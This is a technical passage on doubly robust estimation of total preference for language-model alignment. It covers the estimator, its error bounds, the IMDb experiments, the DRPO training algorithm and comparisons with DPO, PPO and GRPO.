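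Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator to sequences of decisions. At step $t$ a system in state $s_t$ takes action $a_t$ and earns reward $r_t$. Let $\hat q(s_t, a_t)$ be the predicted total reward from that step onward, $\hat v(s_t)$ its average over the target policy's actions, and $w_t$ the importance weight of the single action. Without discounting, the estimate follows from working backward from the last step:

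$$\hat V_t = \hat v(s_t) + w_t\big(r_t + \hat V_{t+1} - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Each step uses the single-decision form, with the estimate for the remaining steps included as part of the reward. Jiang and Li assumed that the data policy was known and used the method mainly to reduce variance. Ordinary importance weights multiply along the sequence, so their variance can grow exponentially with its length. A language model also produces text one token at a time, but the estimators for preferences treat the whole response as one action.

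*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the single-response formula to text from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a scoring function picks one. Companies that reach a model only through its public interface often can't see the probabilities needed for the weights. But if a response scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the model's other responses and exact repeats are rare, its weight is approximately $NF^{N-1}$, which depends only on its rank. An analyst can estimate $F$ by sampling more responses and finding the fraction that score lower. With $N = 4$, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 2.9 and one at the median has a weight of 0.5.

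### Adapting the formula to comparisons

A comparison produces one label for two responses, and neither response has a reward of its own. Xu and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model $\hat g$ and the reward with the label $Z$. Each record contributes

$$\begin{aligned}\psi = {}& \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid X)}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y_1)+\hat g(X,y,Y_2)\big] \\ &+ \tfrac12\big[\hat w(X,Y_1)-\hat w(X,Y_2)\big]\big[Z-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big],\end{aligned}$$

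and the estimate $\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi)$ is the average of $\psi$ over the $n$ records. The top line is the direct method. The bottom line is a correction built from the residual $Z - \hat g$, the gap between what the person chose and what the preference model predicted.

The minus sign between the weights comes from using each comparison in both orders. Taken as recorded, with $Y_1$ standing in for a response from the target policy and $Y_2$ for its opponent, a comparison contributes

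$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y_2)\big] + \hat w(X,Y_1)\big[Z-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big].$$

Swapping the responses turns the label into $1-Z$ and, for a sensible preference model, turns the prediction into $1-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)$. The residual therefore keeps its size and changes its sign, and the swapped comparison contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y_1)\big] - \hat w(X,Y_2)\big[Z-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big].$$

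$\psi$ is the average of the two versions. Both have the same mean, but averaging them lowers the variance because their corrections partly cancel. When the ratio of target-policy to data-policy probability is the same for both responses, the weights are equal and the label drops out. This is reasonable because moving to the target policy doesn't favor either response.

If a model other than the reference policy wrote the recorded responses, an analyst must multiply each response's weight by its opponent's weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\hat\pi_{\text{data}}$, as with importance sampling. The direct method then also needs new opponents sampled from the reference policy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses such joint weights, and its estimator for human labels also adds a weighted residual to a prediction.

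### Why one correct model is enough

Suppose the preference model is correct, so $\hat g = g^*$. For any given prompt and pair of responses, the average of $Z$ is $g^*$, so the average residual is zero. The weight depends only on the prompt and the responses, so the weighted residual also averages zero, even if the weight is wrong. The correction therefore adds zero on average to the direct method, which averages $p^*(\pi)$ when the preference model is correct.

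**The data policy is correct.** Suppose the weights are right but $\hat g$ is not, and write $d = g^* - \hat g$ for the preference model's error. The half of the correction with $Y_1$'s weight averages

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(X,Y_1)\,d(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[d(X,y,y')\big],$$

by the same change of measure that justified importance sampling. Since $d$ changes sign when the responses trade places, the half with $Y_2$'s weight has the same average. Together they equal the average of $g^* - \hat g$ over pairs of target and reference responses, which is exactly what the direct method's estimate lacks. Adding the correction gives $p^*(\pi)$.

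The second case requires predictions for the two orders of a pair to sum to 1. A Bradley-Terry model satisfies this automatically, but a language model asked to judge two responses may not, because its answer can depend on the order in which they are presented. Averaging $\hat g(x,y,y')$ with $1-\hat g(x,y',y)$ makes the predictions sum to 1. Setting $\hat g$ to zero everywhere violates this condition, and the pairwise formula then gives an estimate whose average is $p^*(\pi) - \tfrac12$, whereas the single-response formula reduces to plain importance sampling. The neutral choice for comparisons is therefore $\hat g = \tfrac12$.

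### The running example

In the earlier example, the data policy gives A 75% of the time and the target policy gives B 75% of the time. People prefer B to A with probability 0.8, and the true total preference is 0.65. This case combines the wrong preference model, which puts the probability of preferring B to A at 0.6, with the true weights of 1/3 for A and 3 for B.

The direct method predicts $0.25(0.5) + 0.75(0.6) = 0.575$ for the target policy against an opponent A and $0.25(0.4)+0.75(0.5) = 0.475$ against B. The average for a record with one A and one B is 0.525. If B won, the residual is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and the correction is $\tfrac12(3-\tfrac13)(0.4) = 0.533$. If A won, the residual is −0.6 and the correction is −0.8.

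| Recorded pair | Winner | Probability | Direct method | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | A | 0.5625 | 0.575 | 0 | 0.575 |
| A and B | B | 0.3000 | 0.525 | 0.533 | 1.058 |
| A and B | A | 0.0750 | 0.525 | −0.800 | −0.275 |
| B and B | B | 0.0625 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.475 |

Weighting the totals by their probabilities gives

$$0.5625(0.575)+0.3(1.058)+0.075(-0.275)+0.0625(0.475) = 0.65.$$

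The correction removes the direct method's entire bias of −0.1. A single contribution can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, as one does here and another nearly does, so an estimate from very few comparisons can too.

The same calculation for other combinations gives these results:

| Estimator | Predicted preference for B over A | Weights | Mean | Variance per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
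| Direct method | 0.6 | none | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| Importance sampling | none | true | 0.65 | 0.411 |
| Importance sampling | none | wrong | 0.431 | 0.058 |
| Doubly robust | 0.8 (true) | true | 0.65 | 0.115 |
| Doubly robust | 0.6 | true | 0.65 | 0.119 |
| Doubly robust | 0.5 | true | 0.65 | 0.144 |
| Doubly robust | 0.8 (true) | wrong | 0.65 | 0.023 |

With the true weights, even a preference model that predicts 50% for every pair cuts the variance of importance sampling by about two thirds. Replacing the 50% with the wrong model's 0.6 brings the variance close to the true model's. Much of the gain comes from using the comparisons in both orders. When both models are true, the version that uses each comparison only as recorded has a variance of 0.446.

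A bad enough preference model can still make the estimator noisier than importance sampling. If $\hat g$ assigned zero probability to B beating A, the mean would stay at 0.65 but the variance would rise to 0.497. Bang and Robins acknowledge the same problem for missing data, though they expect such extreme errors to be rare in practice.

They also suggest comparing the three estimates to check the models. In the example, when the preference model is wrong, the direct method gives 0.55, while importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator both give 0.65. When the weights are wrong instead, importance sampling gives 0.431, which differs from the other two estimates. The check isn't conclusive, because two wrong models can produce estimates that agree.

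### How large the error is

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 describes the estimator's mean squared error when both fitted models are imperfect. Let $e_g$ be the root mean squared error of $\hat g$ over recorded pairs, and let $e_\pi$ be the root mean square of $\hat\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_{\text{data}} - 1$ over recorded responses. Write $\psi^*$ for the contribution of a record when both models are true. If the importance weights stay below some fixed limit, then

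$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\psi^*)}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{e_g}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{e_\pi}{n}\right) + O\big(e_g^2\,e_\pi^2\big),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ stands for a term whose size is at most a constant multiple of the expression inside it.

The **efficiency bound**, $\operatorname{Var}(\psi^*)/n$, is the smallest large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator can have without parametric assumptions about the prompts, the preferences or the policy that wrote the responses. It is the counterpart of Robins and colleagues' variance bound for missing data. In the example it is $0.115/n$, of which $0.107/n$ comes from disagreement among people and $0.008/n$ from which opponents were recorded. Importance sampling had the same $0.107/n$ plus $0.304/n$ from the choice of responses, and the doubly robust estimator removes nearly all of that $0.304/n$. An analyst who knows the reference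 policy can also remove the $0.008/n$ by averaging the predictions over all possible opponents instead of using the recorded ones.

**An imperfect preference model adds variance of order $O(e_g/n)$.** Wrong predictions leave larger residuals on average, and the weights magnify them. This explains the rise from 0.115 to 0.119 in the example. The term shrinks with more data, even if $e_g$ stays the same.

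An imperfect data policy changes the variance by $O(e_\pi/n)$, because errors in the weights change how strongly each residual counts. These errors can raise or lower the variance. In the last row of the table, the wrong weights are more even than the true ones, and the variance falls to 0.023. This doesn't contradict the efficiency bound, because the calculation uses the true preference function, while the bound applies when that function must be learned from the comparisons.

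**The squared bias, $O(e_g^2 e_\pi^2)$.** The bias itself is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat w(X,Y_1)-w(X,Y_1)\big)\big(g^*(X,Y_1,Y_2)-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big)\Big],$$

the pairwise counterpart of the product in the bandit formula. This is the only term that isn't divided by $n$, so it is the one that more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove. With both of the example's mistakes at once, for instance, the estimate averages 0.5875 at any sample size.

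It follows directly that the estimator is consistent if either model is correctly specified (Corollary 3), because that model's error goes to zero and so does the squared bias. If both errors go to zero and their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the estimator is also efficient, meaning that the ratio of its mean squared error to the efficiency bound approaches 1 (Corollary 4).

The threshold is $n^{-1/2}$ because random error shrinks at that rate, and the bias has to become negligible beside it. Suppose, ignoring constants, that both errors are $n^{-0.3}$. With 10,000 comparisons, each is about 0.063 and their product is about 0.004, below the threshold of 0.01. If both errors are instead $n^{-0.2}$, each is about 0.16 and their product is about 0.025, so the bias dominates. The condition still allows both models to learn more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, which matters because flexible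 models such as neural networks usually do.

Consistency is a weaker guarantee than efficiency. Suppose the preference model has an error that more data does not reduce, and the error in the estimated data policy shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. The bias then also shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. The estimate still converges to the true value, but a standard confidence interval shrinks faster, like $n^{-1/2}$, and would eventually become too narrow to cover the true value.

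### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

Theorem 2 assumes that both models are independent of the comparisons used for the final average. Fitting the models on those same comparisons can make the correction fail. In the extreme case, a large preference model memorizes every label, so each residual is zero, even though residuals on new comparisons would show the model's errors. The estimator then reduces to the direct method with a badly overfitted model.

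The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which Jiang and Li describe as fitting the reward model on one part of the data and computing the estimate on the rest. They add that the target policy must also be independent of the comparisons used to evaluate it. A team that has trained a policy on a preference dataset therefore needs separate comparisons to evaluate it.

Splitting wastes data because the comparisons used for fitting don't enter the average. Cross-fitting avoids this by holding out each part of the data in turn. An analyst divides the comparisons into, say, five equal groups, fits both models on four of them, and computes $\psi$ for each comparison in the fifth. After repeating this for every group, the analyst averages all the values of $\psi$. Each comparison enters the average once, and no model predicts a label it was fitted to. Comparisons that share a prompt should go in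 the same group, or information about the held-out labels can leak into the fit.

Cross-fitting takes a lot of compute for language models because each model must be fitted five times. Xu and colleagues mention it as an option when the models are learned from the same data, but their theory assumes that both models come from outside sources. A developer who already has a preference model trained on other comparisons, and who knows which model wrote the responses, doesn't need to fit either one.

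### A test on movie reviews

Xu and colleagues tested the property on IMDb movie reviews, where they knew the true preferences and data policy. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on 25,000 reviews and had it generate pairs of completions from five-word openings. A sentiment classifier scored each completion for positivity, and the Bradley-Terry model converted the difference between the two scores into a preference probability. They drew preference labels from these probabilities and used DPO to train a target policy on the labels. Comparing the target policy with the original model on 25,000 test openings gave a true total preference of 0.681.

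They then estimated this number 500 times under each of the four combinations of a right or wrong preference model and a right or wrong data policy. The right preference model had generated the labels, and the wrong one gave each pair a random probability between 0 and 1. The right data policy was the model that had written the completions, and the wrong one was the same model before its training on reviews.

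The results matched the theory. The mean squared error was by far the largest when both models were wrong, and it barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. It was far smaller when either model was right and the sample was moderately large. When both were right, it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

A repetition with a seven-billion-parameter model was less tidy. The mean squared errors were:

| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
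|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Only the preference model wrong | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Only the data policy wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both models wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

The squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ when both models are right, as it should. When only the data policy is wrong, the error is larger but keeps falling. When only the preference model is wrong, it levels off near 0.017, a typical error of about 0.13 in the estimated preference, although it should go to zero according to Corollary 3.

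The likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues capped the importance weights, at 100 when the data policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong. Capping distorts the weights. This adds no bias when the preference model is right, because the residuals then average zero under any weights, but it leaves part of a wrong preference model's error uncorrected. Responses that are too rare to appear in the sample but would carry very large weights could have the same effect.

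The test is also easier than most real applications in one respect. Random predictions are uninformative, but they average 50% and so don't favor either response, whereas real preference models tend to have systematic errors, such as favoring longer answers. The correct preference model was exactly right, which no fitted model of human judgment would be. The experiment confirms that the protection exists, but provides little evidence of how much it helps when both models are moderately wrong.

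### Other methods with similar names

Several alignment methods have "robust" or "Dr." in their names without being doubly robust. The "Dr." in Dr. GRPO, for example, stands for "done right". The method removes two normalizing steps that bias the updates in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward for several responses to the same prompt.

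Distributional robustness, unlike double robustness, means preparing for data that differ from the training data, usually by optimizing for the worst case among all distributions within some distance of the observed one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this approach when a model's users have different preferences from the people who labeled its training data. Wu and Qian (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend it to rankings of several responses. A doubly robust estimator instead estimates a single true value, the total preference in the population that produced the labels, and does not account for changes in that population.

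Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, stands for "distributionally robustifying DPO". Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l))}{\beta'}\right)\right],$$

which replaces DPO's plain average over pairs and uses an extra setting $\beta'$. Wu and colleagues present this as optimizing against the worst case, but the formula gives more influence to pairs that the policy already ranks as the label does. If the policy's implied preference for the recorded winner is 90% in one pair and 10% in another, the first pair counts nine times as much when $\beta' = 1$ and 81 times as much when $\beta' = 0.5$. In effect, the method discounts labels that look like mistakes.

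Two other variants of DPO deal with mistaken labels more explicitly. cDPO, from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, trains toward a softened target, such as a 90% preference for the recorded winner instead of 100%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced rDPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. rDPO assumes that a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, below one half, is flipped at random, and adjusts the loss so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting policy's shortfall that grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are.

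Double robustness does not protect against flipped labels, because the estimator treats $g^*$ as the probability of the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. If 10% of the labels in the running example were flipped at random, the doubly robust estimate would converge to $0.9(0.65)+0.1(0.35) = 0.62$ instead of 0.65, even with a perfect model of the recorded labels and a known data policy.

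## Training a policy on the doubly robust estimate

A developer who can estimate the total preference of any policy can also search for the policy with the highest estimate. Xu and colleagues call this doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). It chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\Big\{\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\},$$

where the policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies the network can represent. IPO has the same objective when data are unlimited, but DRPO estimates total preference explicitly and can correct the estimate with importance weights.

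In the example with responses A and B, a policy that gives B with probability $p$ has a true total preference of $0.425 + 0.3p$. The wrong preference model, which puts the preference for B over A at 0.6 instead of 0.8, gives $0.475 + 0.1p$ and so understates the benefit of giving B more often. Adding the correction with the true weights restores the slope of 0.3 on average. With $\beta = 0.2$, a policy trained on the direct method alone would give B 35% of the time, while DRPO would reach 60%, the optimum for the true preferences.

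### The gradient

Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in small steps along the gradient of the objective. The direct-method part averages predictions over responses that the policy itself produces, so changing $\theta$ changes which responses appear. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat g(x,y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat g(x,y,y')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

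The algorithm can therefore sample a few responses and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its predicted chance of winning.

In the correction, the responses are fixed and only the weights depend on $\theta$. Each record contributes

$$\tfrac12\big[\hat w(X,Y_1)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y_1\mid X)-\hat w(X,Y_2)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y_2\mid X)\big]\big[Z-\hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big].$$

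If the policy starts out equal to the data policy, both weights are 1. The correction then adds nothing to the estimate, but its gradient already raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. DPO's gradient has the same form apart from constants. Both methods scale each record's gradient by one minus the probability of the recorded result, but DPO uses the probability implied by the policy, while DRPO uses the one given by the preference model. In DRPO, human labels therefore have the most influence where the preference model predicted them badly. The factor is 0.05 if the preference model gave the actual winner a 95% chance, and 0.8 if it gave 20%.

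### The algorithm

Training software differentiates a loss automatically, so Xu and colleagues construct a surrogate, an expression whose value has no direct meaning but whose gradient is the one above. In the notation used here, their algorithm is:

```
Input: comparisons (x, y1, y2, z), reference policy π_ref, penalty weight β,
       number of samples m, clipping limits

 1  Take the known data policy, or fit an estimate π_data to both responses
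 2  Take an existing preference model g, or fit one to other comparisons
 3  Add a swapped copy (x, y2, y1, 1 − z) of every comparison
 4  Start the policy π at π_ref
 5  For each batch of comparisons:
 6      For each comparison (x, y1, y2, z) in the batch:
 7          Sample responses s_1, ..., s_m from π(· | x)
 8          D = average over j of  g(x, s_j, y2) · log π(s_j | x)
 9          c = clip[π(y1 | x) / π_data(y1 | x)] · (z − g(x, y1, y2)),
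                held constant
10          C = c · log π(y1 | x)
11          K = average over j of  ρ_j − 1 − log ρ_j,
                where ρ_j = π_ref(s_j | x) / π(s_j | x)
12      Take a gradient step that raises the average of  ½(D + C) − βK
```

*Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, the slides for a conference talk by Xu, Ye and colleagues, notes that developers usually use a pretrained or fine-tuned model directly for the first step. For their summarization experiment, Xu, Ye and colleagues used a public model trained on human-written summaries, although other models had written the summaries that people compared. For dialogue, they fitted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to both responses in each record.

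The paper tests DRPO with two kinds of preference model. DRPO-BT applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores from a reward model. DRPO-GPM uses a general preference model, which does not require each response to have a single score.

"Held constant" in line 9 means that differentiation ignores how $c$ depends on $\theta$. Without clipping, this gives exactly the gradient of the weight, $w\nabla\log\pi$. Differentiating a clipped weight directly would give a zero gradient outside the limits, so records with extreme weights would drop out of the correction. Holding the clipped weight constant keeps those records but reduces their influence. Xu and colleagues set the limits at 0.04 and 2.5, which makes training steadier but leaves some of the preference model's error uncorrected.

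The published loss includes the factor ½ in line 12, but averaging over each comparison and its swapped copy already supplies the ½ in the estimator. As written, the loss therefore halves the estimate but not the penalty, so the published setting of $\beta = 0.04$ acts like 0.08 in the objective.

### The penalty borrowed from GRPO

The expression for $K$, $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, comes from GRPO. The simplest single-sample estimate of the KL divergence is $-\log\rho$. GRPO's estimate has the same average because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's responses, but it is never negative and usually varies less, which is why Xu and colleagues chose it.

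However, an estimate can have the right average and the wrong gradient. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out, differentiating a sampled KL estimate generally does not produce the gradient of the divergence. The calculation leaves out the effect of $\theta$ on which responses the policy produces. For GRPO's version applied to whole responses, the average gradient is

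$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\rho\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, with the two policies exchanged.

In the example, where the reference policy gives B 25% of the time, the intended and actual gradients with respect to the log-odds of B are similar at first. They are 0.41 and 0.50 when the policy gives B 75% of the time, and 0.06 and 0.74 when it gives B 99% of the time. The implemented penalty therefore has a much larger gradient than intended when the policy almost never gives one of the reference policy's responses.

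This doesn't seem to cause serious trouble in training, though it may reduce performance somewhat. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, placing either estimate in the loss or in the reward. The combination GRPO uses trained stably. Using $-\log\rho$ as a penalty in the reward was the only one of the four combinations with an unbiased gradient, and it produced models that did better on mathematics and other subjects. Those tasks had checkable answers instead of human preferences, so the advantage may not carry over. The change would be easy to make in DRPO by removing $K$ and adding a multiple of $\log\rho_j$, held constant, to the prediction in line 8.

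Line 8 also omits a baseline, a common way to reduce noise. Because $\hat g$ is positive, each update raises the log-probability of every sampled response, though more for the better ones. Shah and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and usually reduces noise, which matters when there are only two or three samples.

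### What each step costs

DRPO's cost per update is close to that of PPO and well above that of DPO, mainly because it generates new text during training.

| | DPO | PPO pipeline | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fitted beforehand | none | reward model | preference model, and data policy if unknown |
| New responses per prompt | none | one or more | two or three in the experiments |
| Scoring of new responses | none | reward model | preference model, against a recorded response |
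| Value network | no | yes | no |
| Use of human labels in policy training | direct | only through the reward model | direct and through the preference model |

Line 7 is usually the slowest step because a language model writes a response one token at a time, whereas it can compute the probability of an existing response in a single pass. The data policy's probabilities for the recorded responses and the preference model's predictions for the recorded pairs never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. The correction then adds little computation to each update beyond the policy's pass over the recorded responses.

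PPO normally trains a value network, which predicts the reward of a partly written response to make the gradient less noisy. DRPO does not use a value network. Xu and colleagues report that PPO could collapse at low numerical precision because its value network failed to fit, so they ran PPO with 32-bit numbers and DRPO with 16-bit numbers. They sampled three responses per prompt for summaries and two for dialogue. More samples would bring diminishing returns, since sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

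### From one fixed policy to the best of many

Theorem 2 bounds the estimator's error for a policy chosen in advance. DRPO chooses a policy because its estimate is high, which favors policies whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all have a true total preference of 0.5, and their estimates are unbiased and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate will be about 0.565 on average, which is 0.065 too high.

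A guarantee for the chosen policy must therefore limit the largest error in the whole class. Let $\pi^\circ$ be the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest true total preference. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is $p^*(\pi^\circ) - p^*(\hat\pi)$, the total preference lost by choosing $\hat\pi$ instead. Because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized estimate, $\pi^\circ$ cannot score higher on it, and rearranging gives

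$$\begin{aligned}p^*(\pi^\circ)-p^*(\hat\pi)\;\le\;& \big[p^*(\pi^\circ)-\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi^\circ)\big]+\big[\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\hat\pi)-p^*(\hat\pi)\big]\\&+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket concerns a policy that does not depend on the data, so the earlier theorem is enough for it. The second concerns the policy that the data selected. Xu and colleagues bound both by the largest error over all policies in $\Pi$. Their Theorem 5 has these premises:

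- **Coverage for the whole class.** For every policy in $\Pi$, both the true and the estimated importance weights stay below a fixed limit $1/\varepsilon$.
- **Limited complexity.** The class has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) index $v$, which measures how many different patterns its members can fit.
- **Independent models.** The preference model and the estimated data policy come from other data, or the analyst uses cross-fitting.

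The regret is then

$$O\!\left(\beta+\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}+\frac{v}{n}+e_\pi\,e_g\right),$$

where $e_\pi$ and $e_g$ are the errors of the data policy and the preference model, as in Theorem 2. The terms with $v$ are the price of searching. They grow with the flexibility of the class and shrink as comparisons accumulate. The errors of the fitted models again enter only as a product. Corollary 6 follows directly: if either model is correctly specified and $\beta$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, the regret goes to zero.

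The condition on $\beta$ is necessary because a fixed penalty limits how much the policy can improve, however much data there is. Under the coverage premise, the penalty lowers the policy's score by at most about $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and weights up to 100, that is 0.18, which is large on a scale where 0.5 means no improvement and 1 is the maximum. The actual reduction may be far smaller, and in the example with A and B it would be about 0.0005.

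The complexity premise makes Theorem 5 hard to apply to real language models. A neural network's VC index is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. For a policy with one billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{v/n}$ would be about 100, but regret cannot exceed 1. Similar bounds for other methods have the same weakness. The theorem shows how the errors combine, but it cannot be used to predict how well a particular training run will do.

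It also assumes that training finds the maximum of the objective. Experiments in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) give reason to doubt this. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to maximize preference probabilities under a KL penalty, using either fitted preference models or the exact model that had generated the labels. Using the true preferences did not systematically help. In one run with the true preferences and a strong penalty, the trained model won only 45% of comparisons with its starting point, while an unchanged model would have scored 50%. Across all runs, the win rate was strongly related to the final training loss (p < 0.0001) but not to the choice between true and fitted preferences (p = 0.97). If these results carry over to DRPO, removing bias from the objective might matter less than optimizing it well.

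### Total preference and expected reward

The PPO pipeline trains a policy for high expected reward, and DRPO trains one for high total preference. Xu and colleagues state that under the Bradley-Terry model the same policy maximizes both. This is true if the policy class contains a policy that always gives the highest-reward response to each prompt. The probability that $y$ beats $y'$, $\sigma(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))$, rises with the reward of $y$ for any $y'$. The response with the highest reward therefore also has the highest average chance of winning, and a policy that always gives it is best by both measures. Zhang and Ranganath prove the same for every opponent distribution and every increasing transformation of the preference probability.

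If no such policy is available, the two objectives can disagree. In the earlier example, a policy that always earned reward 1 won more comparisons than one that earned 4 or −1 with equal chance, although the second had the higher average reward. A developer might face this choice if the network could not distinguish the prompts where the riskier answers earn 4 from those where they earn −1. A policy that could distinguish them would beat both on either measure, so the conflict comes from the limits of the policy class. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses in which the policy with the higher expected reward loses to the other, though only in 50.5% of comparisons.

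A KL penalty causes a similar conflict even in an unrestricted class. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(r^*/\beta)$ when the objective is reward, and by $\exp(q/\beta)$ when it is total preference, where $q$ is the response's chance of beating the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a response with reward 0. We can choose the two penalty weights so that both objectives raise the probability of a response with reward 2, relative to one with reward 0, by a factor of 7.4. With those weights, the reward objective raises the probability of a response with reward 5, relative to one with reward 2, by a factor of 20, while total preference raises it by a factor of only 1.8.

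The equivalence matters later for Xu and colleagues' Theorem 7, which compares DRPO's expected reward with that of PPO and DPO. The proof assumes that the best policy is in the class. Together with the coverage premise, this requires the data policy to give the best response to each prompt with probability at least $\varepsilon$. That is plausible when there are a few possible answers. But a 100-token response would have a probability of about $10^{-30}$ even if the data policy gave each token a probability of one half.

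*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes how to recover the reward objective when the Bradley-Terry model holds, by learning the reward difference behind each preference probability and maximizing its average. DRPO would lose its correction if it adopted this method. The correction works because the label $Z$ has mean $g^*$. No function of a single yes-or-no label has the log-odds of $g^*$ as its mean, so the residual could not correct errors in a predicted reward difference.

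Neither total preference nor expected reward is the right objective in every case. Zhang and Ranganath's definition of a win rate allows any increasing transformation of the preference probability, and under the Bradley-Terry model one such transformation gives expected reward. So expected reward is not ruled out by their argument that only a win rate respects both people's preferences and how often a model gives each response. In practice, total preference has an advantage for responses that nearly everyone prefers. Whether such a response has reward 4 or 5 depends on whether 18 or 7 people in 1,000 prefer a response with reward 0, which is hard to learn from noisy labels. Expected reward counts that difference as much as the one between 0 and 1. But if large rewards do reflect large benefits, total preference undervalues them.

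### Preferences with cycles

A group's preferences can be intransitive even if each person's are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, who rank three responses from best to worst as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

With such a cycle, the reference policy alone determines which response DRPO favors. If the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, each wins half the time, and the objective is the same for every policy apart from the penalty. If it almost always gives C, the best policy gives B and wins about 67% of comparisons. If a developer then makes this policy the new reference and trains again with a light penalty, the best response is A, and after another round it is C. Each new policy wins about 67% of comparisons with the previous one, yet after three rounds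 the policy favors C again, as the original reference did.

Cycles do less harm to the estimate itself. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. They prove this by setting the derivative of the fitting loss with respect to each response's reward to zero. The proof requires unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score.

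DRPO-BT benefits from this because total preference depends only on average win rates against the reference policy. If that policy also generated the data, the direct method estimates these win rates correctly despite the cycles. In the doubly robust estimator's bias formula, the preference model's error then averages to zero over opponents for each response, so the bias vanishes even if the weights are wrong. In Xing's example, A beats both rivals but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. B does win more often than A against an equal mix of the three, so the fit is right about total preference. The result no longer holds if the reward model learned from another policy's responses, because the best fit then matches win rates against different opponents.

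Munos and colleagues avoid the dependence on a fixed reference by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[g^*(X,y,y')\big].$$

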